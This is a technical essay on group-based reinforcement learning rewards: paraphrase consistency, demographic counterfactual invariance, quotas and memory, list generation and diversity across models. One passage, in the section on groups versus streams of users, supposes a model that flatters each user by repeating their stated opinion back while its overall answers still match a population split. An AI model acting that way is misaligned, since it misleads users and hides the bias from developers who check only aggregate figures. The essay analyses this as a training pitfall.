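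Majority rewards can also make a model less consistent across prompts. If the model says yes 60% of the time to one wording of a question and 40% of the time to another, training on each wording separately leads it to always say yes to the first and always say no to the second.

### Agreement between paraphrases

Paraphrased Set GRPO (PS-GRPO), the method that *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* introduces, rewards agreement across wordings. For each question, the algorithm goes through these steps:

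1. Write several paraphrases. The experiments used six.
2. Sample several rollouts for each paraphrase. The experiments used four.
3. Give each rollout its average similarity to the rollouts for the other paraphrases.
4. Compute GRPO advantages separately for each paraphrase.

To save computation, the experiments compared each rollout with one rollout from each of three randomly chosen paraphrases. Subtracting the mean reward causes no bias here, because each rollout's reward compares it only with answers to other wordings.

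The reward itself favours more than consistency. If two wordings both produce yes half the time, the model treats them identically, but two random answers agree only half the time. If both wordings always produce yes, the answers always agree. Let p(y) and q(y) be the probabilities of answer y under the two wordings. The expected agreement is then

Σ p(y)q(y) = ½[Σ p(y)² + Σ q(y)²] − ½ Σ (p(y) − q(y))²

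The first term on the right is the average collision probability, which rises as answers become less varied. Only the second term, half the squared distance between the two distributions, concerns consistency.

| Probability of yes, two wordings | Agreement | Average collision probability | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% and 60% | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0 |
| 60% and 90% | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
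| 100% and 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A model that says yes 60% of the time to one wording and 90% of the time to the other gets a higher reward than a model that says yes 60% of the time to both. For a survey simulator with a 60/40 target, this reward would replace a small inconsistency with the larger error of always saying yes. If a question has one correct answer, the pressure toward a single answer is harmless as long as the model settles on the correct one.

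A developer who wants consistency alone can reward the negative squared distance. For exact-match answers, each rollout then earns

2 × (share of its answer among the other wording's rollouts − share among the other rollouts for its own wording)

This is the witness advantage of Arabi and colleagues, with the other wording's answers as the target. It needs the same correction when GRPO subtracts the mean. Suppose six of eight rollouts answer yes to one wording and four of eight to the other. For the first wording, a yes receives −0.43 and a no +0.71, so yes becomes less common. For the second, a yes receives +0.64 and a no −0.36, so yes becomes more common. Once the two distributions match, the average reward is zero for every answer and the reward stops shifting them. The agreement reward, by contrast, would keep pushing two wordings that both produce yes 75% of the time toward 100%.

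### What the paraphrase experiments found

The PS-GRPO experiments trained models that answer questions using retrieved documents. Different wordings of a question often retrieve different documents, which adds to the inconsistency of the answers. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B in percent. Accuracy is exact match for the two datasets with short answers and a judge model's verdict for the two with long answers. Consistency is how often the judge model rated answers to different wordings as giving the same information.

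| Dataset | Accuracy, before and after | Consistency, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, short answers | 56 and 77 | 77.8 and 91.3 |
| HotpotQA, short answers | 37 and 45 | 62.5 and 73.6 |
| ELI5, long answers | 74 and 78 | 62.8 and 72.7 |
| Natural Questions, long answers | 61 and 59 | 53.2 and 59.3 |

For short answers, the reward combined agreement and accuracy. For long answers, it was agreement alone, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The results have no error bars, so the two-point loss on Natural Questions may be noise.

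An ablation with Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA tested the agreement and accuracy rewards separately and together. Exact-match accuracy was 42% before training, 51.5% after training on agreement alone, 54% on accuracy alone and 60% on both. Rewarding agreement therefore helped the model find correct answers, as the premise behind majority rewards predicts. The PS-GRPO paper suggests that wrong answers are less likely to recur when the wording and the documents change.

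These consistency scores come from greedy decoding, in which the model always takes its most probable next token, so each wording gets only one answer. The model can't raise its score just by becoming more certain of the answers it already gives. The scores are therefore good evidence that answers to different wordings moved closer together.

Two results are evidence against the concern that the model had merely settled on fixed phrases or answers specific to one dataset. When the researchers measured similarity by meaning instead of shared words, overlap in wording between answers on Natural Questions fell from 22.8% to 18.5%, but judged consistency stayed at about 60%. A model trained on Natural Questions was also more consistent on ELI5 than the untrained model, with no loss of accuracy. Neither test measured how much repeated answers to the same wording vary, which is where the formula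 predicts a loss of variety.

The team accepts that rewarding agreement can favour trivial or wrong answers, and notes that the agreement reward keeps rising as the reference penalty weakens. They argue that consistently wrong answers are still better than contradictory wrong ones. But contradictions can alert a user to an error, and the team also warns that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative.

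Poor paraphrases are another risk, because rewarding agreement between questions that differ in meaning trains the model to ignore the difference. One paraphrasing model turned a question about a person's nationality into one about their ethnic background. The team reduced the problem for short-answer questions by giving the paraphrasing model the correct answer, but did not do this for long-answer questions. On HotpotQA, exact-match accuracy was 27.4% for paraphrases written without the answer, compared with 37% for the original questions.

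### Equal entropy does not mean equal content

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, compared answers to male and female versions of the same question. Their reward combines two terms. One favours high entropy, calculated from how often each symbol appears in a response. The other favours a small difference in entropy between responses to the two versions.

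This entropy describes the text of one response, not the policy's distribution over responses, so the reward doesn't push the policy toward a single answer as rewarding agreement does. It also doesn't compare content, so "Take the job, not the course" and "Take the course, not the job" have the same entropy despite giving opposite advice. It is also a poor measure of helpfulness, since a random string of characters would score higher than normal English.

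Prabhune and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on questions about jobs and investments. For jobs, the average entropy before training was 4.56 for male prompts and 4.62 for female prompts, and afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investments, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. Neither gap was statistically significant even before training (p = 0.07 and 0.16). Of the 51 individual questions in their results, three had a significant difference at the 5% level before training and two did afterwards, which matches the two or three that chance alone would produce.

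### Four ways to connect two demographic versions

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of prompts that differ only in a word, such as "male" versus "female" or "black" versus "white". A model is counterfactually invariant if changing such a word doesn't change its behaviour when the word is irrelevant to the request.

Ordinary GRPO can make the problem worse, because the reward model may prefer different responses for different people. Demir and colleagues scored identical responses under both versions of each prompt. The average score was 0.243 higher under the white prompt than the black one, and 0.236 higher under the male prompt than the female one. GRPO cancels constant differences like these. But each response also got a bonus, of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender, under the prompt the model had written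 it for. GRPO doesn't cancel this bonus, so it trains the model to tailor its responses to each demographic group.

Response Matching, one of four remedies compared, adds a penalty on the distance between the model's next-token probabilities under the two prompts, given the same text so far. Because the penalty compares distributions, it doesn't favour a single answer, but it does penalise harmless differences, such as "he" in place of "she".

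Reward Symmetrization scores each response twice, once under its own prompt and once under the other prompt with the demographic words swapped, and averages the two scores. Demir and colleagues point out that a response with scores of 10 and 2 then beats one with 5 and 5, and that the method never compares the model's responses to the two prompts.

The averaged reward still favours invariance more than this suggests. A response and its swapped version always get the same average, so responses rank in the same order for both prompts. If one response is best, an ideally trained policy gives it to both people, with only the demographic words changed. But that could be the response that scores 10 for one person and 2 for the other. In practice, training stops before the policy is ideal, and the two prompts can get different answers when responses have nearly equal averages.

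Reward Expectation Matching compares the policy's behaviour on the two prompts directly. If μ and μ′ are the average rewards for the two prompts, it adds the penalty

½(μ − μ′)²

This penalty is a group objective, because its effect on one response depends on how well the model does on both prompts. Its gradient is

(μ − μ′)(∇μ − ∇μ′)

so following the penalty lowers the higher average and raises the lower one. In practice, the method adjusts each response's usual GRPO reward by

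−α × (gap between the averages) × (response's reward − mean of the others)

for the prompt with the higher average, and by the same amount with a plus sign for the other prompt. To avoid the bias of a plug-in score, the gap leaves out the response being scored.

In the savings example, the adjustment with α = 0.1 lowers the reward for the man's best response from 1.41 to 1.06 and raises the reward for the woman's best response from 1.41 to 1.86. Training still improves the advice to both, but improves the woman's faster. With this spread of scores, the gap would have to exceed about 10.6 points before training made the man's advice worse.

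The weakness of this method is that scores for different prompts may not share a scale. Developers train reward models on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't affect how well the model fits the data. If a reward model scores identical responses 0.24 higher when the prompt comes from a white user, the policy can match the average scores only by giving white users responses that are worse by 0.24.

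Transformed Reward Expectation Matching solves this by scoring both sets of responses under the same prompt. Under the woman's prompt, the algorithm scores the responses written for her and those written for the man, with "he" changed to "she" and so on. It does the reverse under the man's prompt and penalises the squared gap between the two sets' scores under each prompt. Any constant that the reward model adds for a prompt affects both sets equally and cancels.

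The swap uses fixed rules that leave phrases such as "Black Friday" alone. However, the rules don't change names, and they also swap words that refer to other people in the response. Demir and colleagues chose rules because calling a language model for every response would be slow and could introduce new demographic differences.

### Results on demographic pairs

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts, 1,636 about race and 946 about gender. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 1,737 pairs as invariant, meaning both versions should get the same advice. It labelled 379 as dependent, meaning the demographic word changes what a correct answer contains, and 466 as agnostic, meaning either approach is reasonable.

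Qwen3-4B-Base was fine-tuned on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, then trained for 1,000 steps on invariant pairs with 16 responses per prompt. All the methods reached similar reward on separate prompts without demographic words. Ordinary GRPO finished with the largest gap on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest accuracy on questions that require equal treatment.

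Three language models judged the written responses for changes in substance, assumed ability and tone, and for unrequested comments about race or gender. Ordinary GRPO scored lowest on all four, and Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored highest overall. In one pair of prompts, a user wanted help choosing a Medicare plan for their "white grandma" in one and their "black grandma" in the other. The GRPO model recommended "culturally competent" support for the black grandmother and suggested searching for a "Black Medicare navigator". Both responses from Transformed Reward Expectation Matching scored at least 95.3 out of 100, while the worse GRPO response scored 46.9.

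Each judge saw only one response and had to imagine how the model would have answered the other version. A high score therefore means only that a response doesn't look tailored to race or gender, and the two responses may still give different advice. Agreement between the judges, corrected for chance, was only fair. Demir and colleagues chose α = 0.1 partly because it gave the highest judge score, a choice that may slightly favour their method.

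Response Matching did well on multiple-choice tests but much worse on written answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, one model gave a white user general advice and told a Black user about Black-led financial institutions, with dubious statistics about Black savers. The average distance between the next-token distributions for this pair was only about 0.005. An average over hundreds of tokens can be small even if a few tokens make the two responses diverge.

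None of the methods kept the model as even-handed as it was before reinforcement learning. With the transformed method, responses written for a person's own demographic group still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than responses written for the other group. The method penalises these gaps, which were close to zero at the start. A penalty with a fixed weight allows some gap to remain if closing it would lower the reward too much.

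### When the demographic word should matter

A request for notable female filmmakers should get a different answer from a request for male ones, and sex can change a health risk assessment. Penalising these differences would make the model less useful. Demir and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment that also included such dependent prompts, along with prompts without demographic words. They applied the penalty only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest.

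On dependent pairs, the judges' scores fell with ordinary GRPO but stayed close to their starting level with Reward Symmetrization and the transformed method. On agnostic pairs, such as gift recommendations, both of these methods scored higher than ordinary GRPO, whether the judges looked for equal treatment or appropriate tailoring.

The multiple-choice results were less favourable. The transformed method was less accurate than ordinary GRPO on questions that require different treatment, and the DiscrimEval gap grew to the same size under all three methods. The model had partly learned to distinguish relevant from irrelevant traits, but the penalty also suppressed some differences that should have remained. The results also depend on how requests are labelled, and deciding which ones should ignore race or gender is partly a moral judgment.

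### Fairness constraints on the reward model

Developers can also try to correct the reward model before they train the policy. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) trains the reward model to predict people's choices between responses while limiting how much its predictions differ between demographic groups. One version limits differences in the average probability that the reward model gives to the response people preferred. Another applies this limit separately to pairs the model ranks correctly and pairs it ranks incorrectly. A third applies it within categories that may legitimately matter, such as age.

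The policy then trains on an ordinary per-response reward, so this approach needs no paired prompts or group scores. Choi and colleagues claim that the resulting policy is at least as fair as one trained on an unconstrained reward model, apart from a small error term. But equal prediction rates don't guarantee equal treatment. Suppose annotators prefer reassuring advice for women and technical advice for men. A reward model that predicts 80% of the choices for each group satisfies the limit on average predictions but still trains the policy to treat men and women differently.

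The main tests used the reward model to choose multiple-choice answers or to pick the best of ten generated responses. On questions without enough information to decide, the version that limits average differences reduced a stereotype score for Gemma-2-2B from 14.7 to 6.8, while accuracy fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. These results were compared with the original language model, not with an unconstrained reward model trained on the same data, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. The tests also don't show whether the benefit persists after reinforcement learning.

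### Equal quality with different advice

Equal average reward is a much weaker condition than equal treatment. A model might tell a man to invest in shares and a woman to keep her money in a savings account. If the reward model gives both responses a 7, the gap is zero and the penalty has no effect. Scoring both responses under the same prompt doesn't help if the reward model rates them equally for either person. Reliability can also differ when the averages are equal. One person's responses might always score 7, while the other's score 4 half the time and 10 the other half.

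In one example from Reward Symmetrization, a man who asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages got a neutral comparison, but the model told a woman that a fixed rate was safer because women have lower average incomes and more career breaks. A reader could find both answers clear and helpful without noticing that the model had steered only the woman.

The reward has to compare content to detect such differences. The distance reward for paraphrases could do this if it measured how similar the advice is instead of counting exact matches. Each response would earn more for resembling the swapped responses to the other prompt and less for resembling other responses to its own. Demir and colleagues didn't test this, and the result would depend on whether the similarity measure could separate a recommendation from the wording around it.

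Essays for and against a car ban have to make different arguments, so the right goal is equal quality. Matching average rewards therefore fits this case better than it fits savings advice. But swapping a few words can't turn an essay for the ban into one against it, so the developer can't use the swap to put both essays on the same scale. The penalty would work only if the reward model already graded both sides by the same standard.

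## Which patterns across conversations can independent samples not produce?

A model that handles every conversation separately can produce a yes half the time, but it can't guarantee that exactly five of ten users get a yes. That requires a record of earlier answers, a way of numbering the conversations or a central system that assigns the answers. No reward can remove this limit, because it comes from how people use the model. Separately, a training group usually contains several responses to one prompt, while real use involves different people, contexts and long exchanges, so the pattern a developer cares about may never occur inside a group.

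### Independent answers cannot fill a quota

If a policy says yes with probability p in each of ten separate conversations, the chance of exactly five yeses is

252 p⁵(1 − p)⁵

If a policy says yes with probability p, independently each time, the probability of exactly five yeses in ten responses is highest at p = 0.5, where it is 24.6%. A reward of 1 for every group with five yeses and five noes would train the policy to say yes half the time. After that, more training could not raise the average reward, and about three groups in four would still not have five of each answer.

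With more conversations, the share of yeses tends to get closer to the target, but the count becomes less likely to match the target exactly. Over 1,000 independent conversations, each with a 50% chance of a yes, the share has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, but the chance of exactly 500 yeses is only 2.5%. Independent answers are therefore good enough for a survey simulator, whose users want proportions.

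Independent samples work less well when users compete for the same thing. Suppose 100 people ask where to eat tonight, and ten equally good restaurants have ten free tables each. A booking system that assigned the tables would seat everyone. A policy that recommends each restaurant 10% of the time is as varied as possible, but on average about 12 people will find their restaurant full.

Conversations can coordinate without a central system if each has access to a record of the earlier answers, or if they share a random number and each has its position in the queue. For example, a shared coin toss could determine whether odd-numbered or even-numbered users get a yes. Each user then has a 50% chance of either answer, and any ten consecutive users get five yeses and five noes. Without queue positions, the shared number can change the probability of a yes, but two conversations that receive the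 same number still answer independently with that same probability, so they differ at most half the time.

### When memory helps

Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, worked out when an agent gains from remembering what it has done. In their example, an agent starts between two rooms, has just enough steps to explore both, and should spread its visits as evenly as possible. A memoryless policy chooses each move only from the agent's current position, so the best it can do in the middle is go left or right at random. If it picks each with equal probability, half of all runs explore one room twice and miss the other. An agent that remembers where it has been can explore both rooms in every run, whereas the memoryless policy's visits are even only on average over many runs.

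Mutti and colleagues prove that this holds generally. By randomising, a memoryless policy can produce any average distribution of visits that a policy with memory can, so memory doesn't help when the objective is computed on the average over infinitely many runs. When it is computed on a single run, some deterministic policy with memory is always optimal, and it does strictly better than every memoryless policy whenever the best memoryless policy has to randomise. The loss from lacking memory depends on how often the random choice is wrong and how much a wrong choice lowers the objective.

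A chatbot that starts each conversation from scratch is in the same position as the agent in the middle. Randomising is enough if the developer cares about the long-run share of yeses, but not if the split among today's ten users matters.

In their paper on convex reinforcement learning, Mutti and colleagues tested policies on a task that resembles a quota. To match an expert, an agent had to spend a third of its 12 steps in one state and two thirds in another. The policy with memory matched the expert exactly in every run, while the policy that was optimal for infinitely many trials sometimes missed the split. Twelve independent draws with the right probabilities would produce the exact split only 24% of the time.

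Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. They suggest remembering only the last few steps or a compact summary of the history. In a simplified version of the two-room problem, remembering the last two positions was enough, but in another small environment, policies that remembered less than the full history performed worse. Both environments had only three states and at most ten steps.

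A quota needs very little memory. The model needs only the number of yeses it has given and the number of conversations that remain. Even a count of conversations may be enough, since a policy can say yes in odd-numbered conversations and no in even-numbered ones. But if some users leave before they get an answer, that count no longer determines how many heard yes, and the model needs a record of the answers users received.

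Within one conversation, a language model has this kind of memory because its input includes the earlier messages, so it can alternate between two suggestions or avoid repeating a joke. A new conversation starts without those messages unless the developer supplies them.

### A group for one prompt is not a stream of users

Even when independent answers would be good enough, training may measure the wrong variety. Let p_x be the probability of yes in context x, where the context includes the wording of the question and everything the user said earlier. If p̄ is the average across contexts, then

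p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p_x(1 − p_x) + variance of p_x

The left side measures how mixed the answers are across all users. A group of responses to one prompt gives information only about the first term on the right.

A policy that always says yes in half of the contexts and always says no in the other half gives its users an even mix of answers overall, although every training group is unanimous. A policy that says yes half the time in every context produces the same overall mix, but a diversity reward gives it the highest score and the first policy the lowest.

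Matching a population can go wrong in the same way. If 60% of users favour the car ban and the model repeats each user's opinion back to them, its answers split 60/40 across the population. A developer who checked only this overall split would miss the flattery. Training on the question alone might not prevent it, because the policy can answer in the right proportions when it knows nothing about the user and still agree with any user who reveals a view. The developer would have to sample responses in contexts that reveal the user's view, since training on some prompts transferred only partly to others in the survey experiments.

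### Why sets of whole conversations are expensive

In their note on set reinforcement learning, Hamid and colleagues describe a version for long interactions. It samples n actions at every state, scores them as a set, and then continues from each one. If every reply in a conversation counts as an action, the conversation becomes a tree with nᵗ states at depth t. With four replies at each point, there are over a million states after ten turns.

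The tree lets the developer compare replies that follow the same history, which shows what each reply contributed. Hamid and colleagues consider the tree impractical in most settings, but note that it suits some goals well, such as training a chess program to explore a good tree of positions. If the tree has no fixed end, the weight of later rewards must also shrink at each step by more than a factor of n, the number of branches, or the total could grow without limit. With four branches, a reward ten turns into any one branch then counts for less than a millionth of the same reward at the start.

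Orney and colleagues use the practical version, which treats a whole response as a single action, so the computation needed grows with the number of responses instead of exponentially. A developer could treat a whole conversation the same way. Eight simulated conversations of ten turns each need 80 replies from the model, plus the simulated users' messages.

This saving makes the credit less precise, because all ten replies in a conversation share its advantage, even if only one of them made the conversation useful to the set. The simulated users' messages also differ between conversations, so a set may look varied because the users asked for different things. The conversations also all start from one prompt, so they don't reflect the mix of people who will use the model.

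### Writing the whole set in one response

If a model instead writes all its answers in one response, each answer can depend on the earlier ones, unlike answers in separate responses. A response that lists ten answers to the car question can therefore contain exactly five yeses every time.

This also simplifies the reward, because a list's variety or its distance from a target depends only on the prompt and the list. It is therefore an ordinary per-response reward, and GRPO can compare several lists for the same prompt without dividing credit between their items. The plug-in bias also disappears if the list is long enough to match the target exactly. For example, if the target is 10% yes, the best list of ten answers contains exactly one yes.

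Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B to reason once and then list K different answers, with one point of reward for each correct one. If only one answer is correct, the reward is 1 when the list contains it, as with pass@K. In the paper's medical task, the model read a patient's symptoms and proposed three diagnoses, several of which could be correct.

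| Method | Distinct diagnoses | Score for correct diagnoses | Top diagnosis correct | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-answer training, three separate responses | 62% | 0.62 | 50% | 1,191 |
| Single-answer training, one list | 99% | 0.67 | 42% | 695 |
| List training, one list | 100% | 0.79 | 42% | 677 |

Nearly all the increase in variety came from asking for a list. Training on lists mainly made the additional diagnoses more accurate. The top diagnosis was right less often when the model gave a list, whether or not it had been trained on lists. But on programming problems, the first program in a list from the list-trained model was correct 49% of the time, compared with 29% for single responses from the model trained on single answers.

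The programming results probably overstate the variety, because Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. They give an example of three varied programs that check whether two numbers have the same number of digits. Two of the three convert the numbers to text and compare the lengths, but one of these stores the text in variables first.

A second version of the reward also trains the model to state how likely each answer is to be correct. This worked well for diagnoses. On trivia questions with missing information, the stated probabilities tended to add up to 100%, although the model's list included the correct answer less than 30% of the time.

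### Variety in a list need not reach separate conversations

The table shows that a model can write a varied list and still repeat itself across separate responses. The model trained on single answers gave almost no duplicates within a list, but only 62% of its diagnoses were distinct when it answered three times separately.

Training on lists does not reward the model for closing this gap. The reward for each list is fixed, so always writing the same best list is optimal. Ten users who asked for a list could then all receive the same three diagnoses in the same order, and those who read only the first would all see the same diagnosis.

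In practice, lists vary. Puri and colleagues found about four distinct diagnoses in 30 single answers and eight in ten lists of three. Ten identical lists would have contained only three. But this count covers every position in the lists, so the first answer could still be the same in all ten.

Metaphors provide more direct evidence. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most of the 750 responses contained one metaphor, and 85% of those compared time to a river. Another 132 responses offered a choice of several metaphors. Of the 37 things that the 750 responses compared time to, 26 appeared only in these lists.

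A developer can carry the variety over to separate conversations by adding a step outside the model. A program could ask the model for one list of ten answers and give each of ten users a different item. This is central allocation again, and it works only if the program can detect that the ten users want answers to the same question.

### Separate attempts and a model that reads them

In SPIRAL, the model generates its attempts independently, then writes a final response that can draw on all of them. Hamid and colleagues reward only the final response, so a wrong attempt can gain credit if it contains an idea that helps.

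*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes ParaGator, a similar system with a different reward. It rewards the attempts by pass@k and the final answer for correctness. Since pass@k never favours a wrong attempt on average, an attempt gets no credit for a useful mistake.

Training for a later reader improved coverage across separate attempts. When Hamid and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics without the final step, SPIRAL's pass@k grew faster than GRPO's as they sampled more attempts, with up to 11 times the efficiency. The token probabilities also stayed more spread out during training. Unlike list training, SPIRAL scores sets of separately sampled attempts, so it directly rewards attempts that are useful together.

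SPIRAL's advantage over GRPO depends on how the attempts are combined. The two performed about equally well with majority voting, but SPIRAL was up to 13.5% better when the model repeatedly read groups of four attempts and wrote improved ones. Majority voting discards an unusual attempt unless others reach the same answer, while a model that reads the attempt can still use part of it.

The order of the attempts may also matter, since language models often treat earlier and later text differently. SPIRAL's implementation selects subsets without regard to order. Hamid and colleagues prove that sampling from all orders would restore an unbiased estimate for a score that depends on order. For sets of four from eight attempts, that means choosing among 1,680 ordered sets instead of 70 unordered ones.

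Independent attempts can't divide up the work. If a problem has four promising strategies and each of four attempts independently picks one at random, the attempts cover all four only 9.4% of the time. The final response can't use an idea from a strategy that no attempt tried. Assigning each attempt a different strategy would solve this, but someone or something must first list the strategies.

### Different models can give the same answers

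Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking a different model for a second opinion often produces little new. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and used text embeddings to measure how similar the responses were. For pairs of different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, on a scale where unrelated responses scored 0.1 to 0.2. When asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote exactly the same one.

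These similarity scores are hard to interpret because two responses to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 between responses that answered the same request with different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, a level that Jiang and colleagues use to describe repetition. Same-request pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Neither study compares the models with people answering the same requests, so neither shows how much repetition is normal.

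Jiang and colleagues' best-known example is the metaphor about time, for which they describe two main clusters of responses, rivers and weavers. They shared responses from 43 models with Schaeffer and colleagues, and 90% of those responses used a river while only 3% used weaving. The models do converge on one idea for this request, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased measured variety, so retraining isn't the only way to increase it.

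A reward computed from one model's group contains no information about what other models write, but it can still make different models give the same answer less often. If two models each compare time to a river in 80% of their responses, both give that answer in 64% of paired requests. If each is trained to spread its responses evenly over the same ten comparisons, they agree only 10% of the time. But both models then offer the same ten comparisons, so using both gives a person no more options than using one.

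A developer could penalise answers that other models often give. If the collection of those models' answers is fixed, the penalty is a per-response reward, so on its own it would lead the policy to always give the acceptable answer that is rarest in the collection. If several developers used the same collection, their models could all converge on that answer. A developer would need to combine the penalty with a diversity reward and keep the collection up to date.

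Similarity between models isn't always a fault. If every model correctly reproduced a population's 60/40 split, they would all have the same distribution of answers.

### Impartiality between users

Suppose a company's model handles borderline refund requests and approves half of them at random. Every customer has the same chance, but two customers with identical cases get different decisions half the time. Without coordination, the only way to guarantee them the same decision is to approve all such cases or refuse all of them.

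Suppose a company can afford exactly 50 refunds for 100 equally deserving customers. If it approves each request independently with a probability of 50%, it will give exactly 50 refunds only 8% of the time. A central lottery for the 50 refunds gives every customer the same chance and always stays within the budget.

When nothing is scarce, a model can be impartial across separate conversations, but training it to be so is difficult. Demir and colleagues used paired prompts that differ only in single words, but in a long conversation people also reveal their background through their job, spelling and manner. A model could treat "male" and "female" alike in a short prompt and still respond to these cues. To train against this, a developer would need pairs of whole conversations in which the cues differ and the case stays the same.

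### Keeping commitments

A model needs a record of its promises to reliably keep ones that differ between users, and training on independent conversations can't replace that record. For example, a model might promise a user on Monday to give all the figures in a report in euros, and the user might return on Thursday in a new conversation. If the model has no record of the promise and chooses euros or dollars with equal probability, it breaks the promise half the time. If it always uses euros, it keeps this promise but would break a promise to use dollars for someone else.

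If the context includes a record of the model's earlier promises, a per-response reward can train the model to keep them. For example, the developer can put Monday's promise to use euros in the context, sample several responses to Thursday's message and reward those that use euros. This doesn't teach the model which promises to make, and it may promise something on Monday that it can't do on Thursday. To teach that, the developer has to simulate both conversations as one episode and let Thursday's outcome affect the credit for Monday's reply. The reward must also credit useful promises, or the model could avoid breaking promises by never making any.
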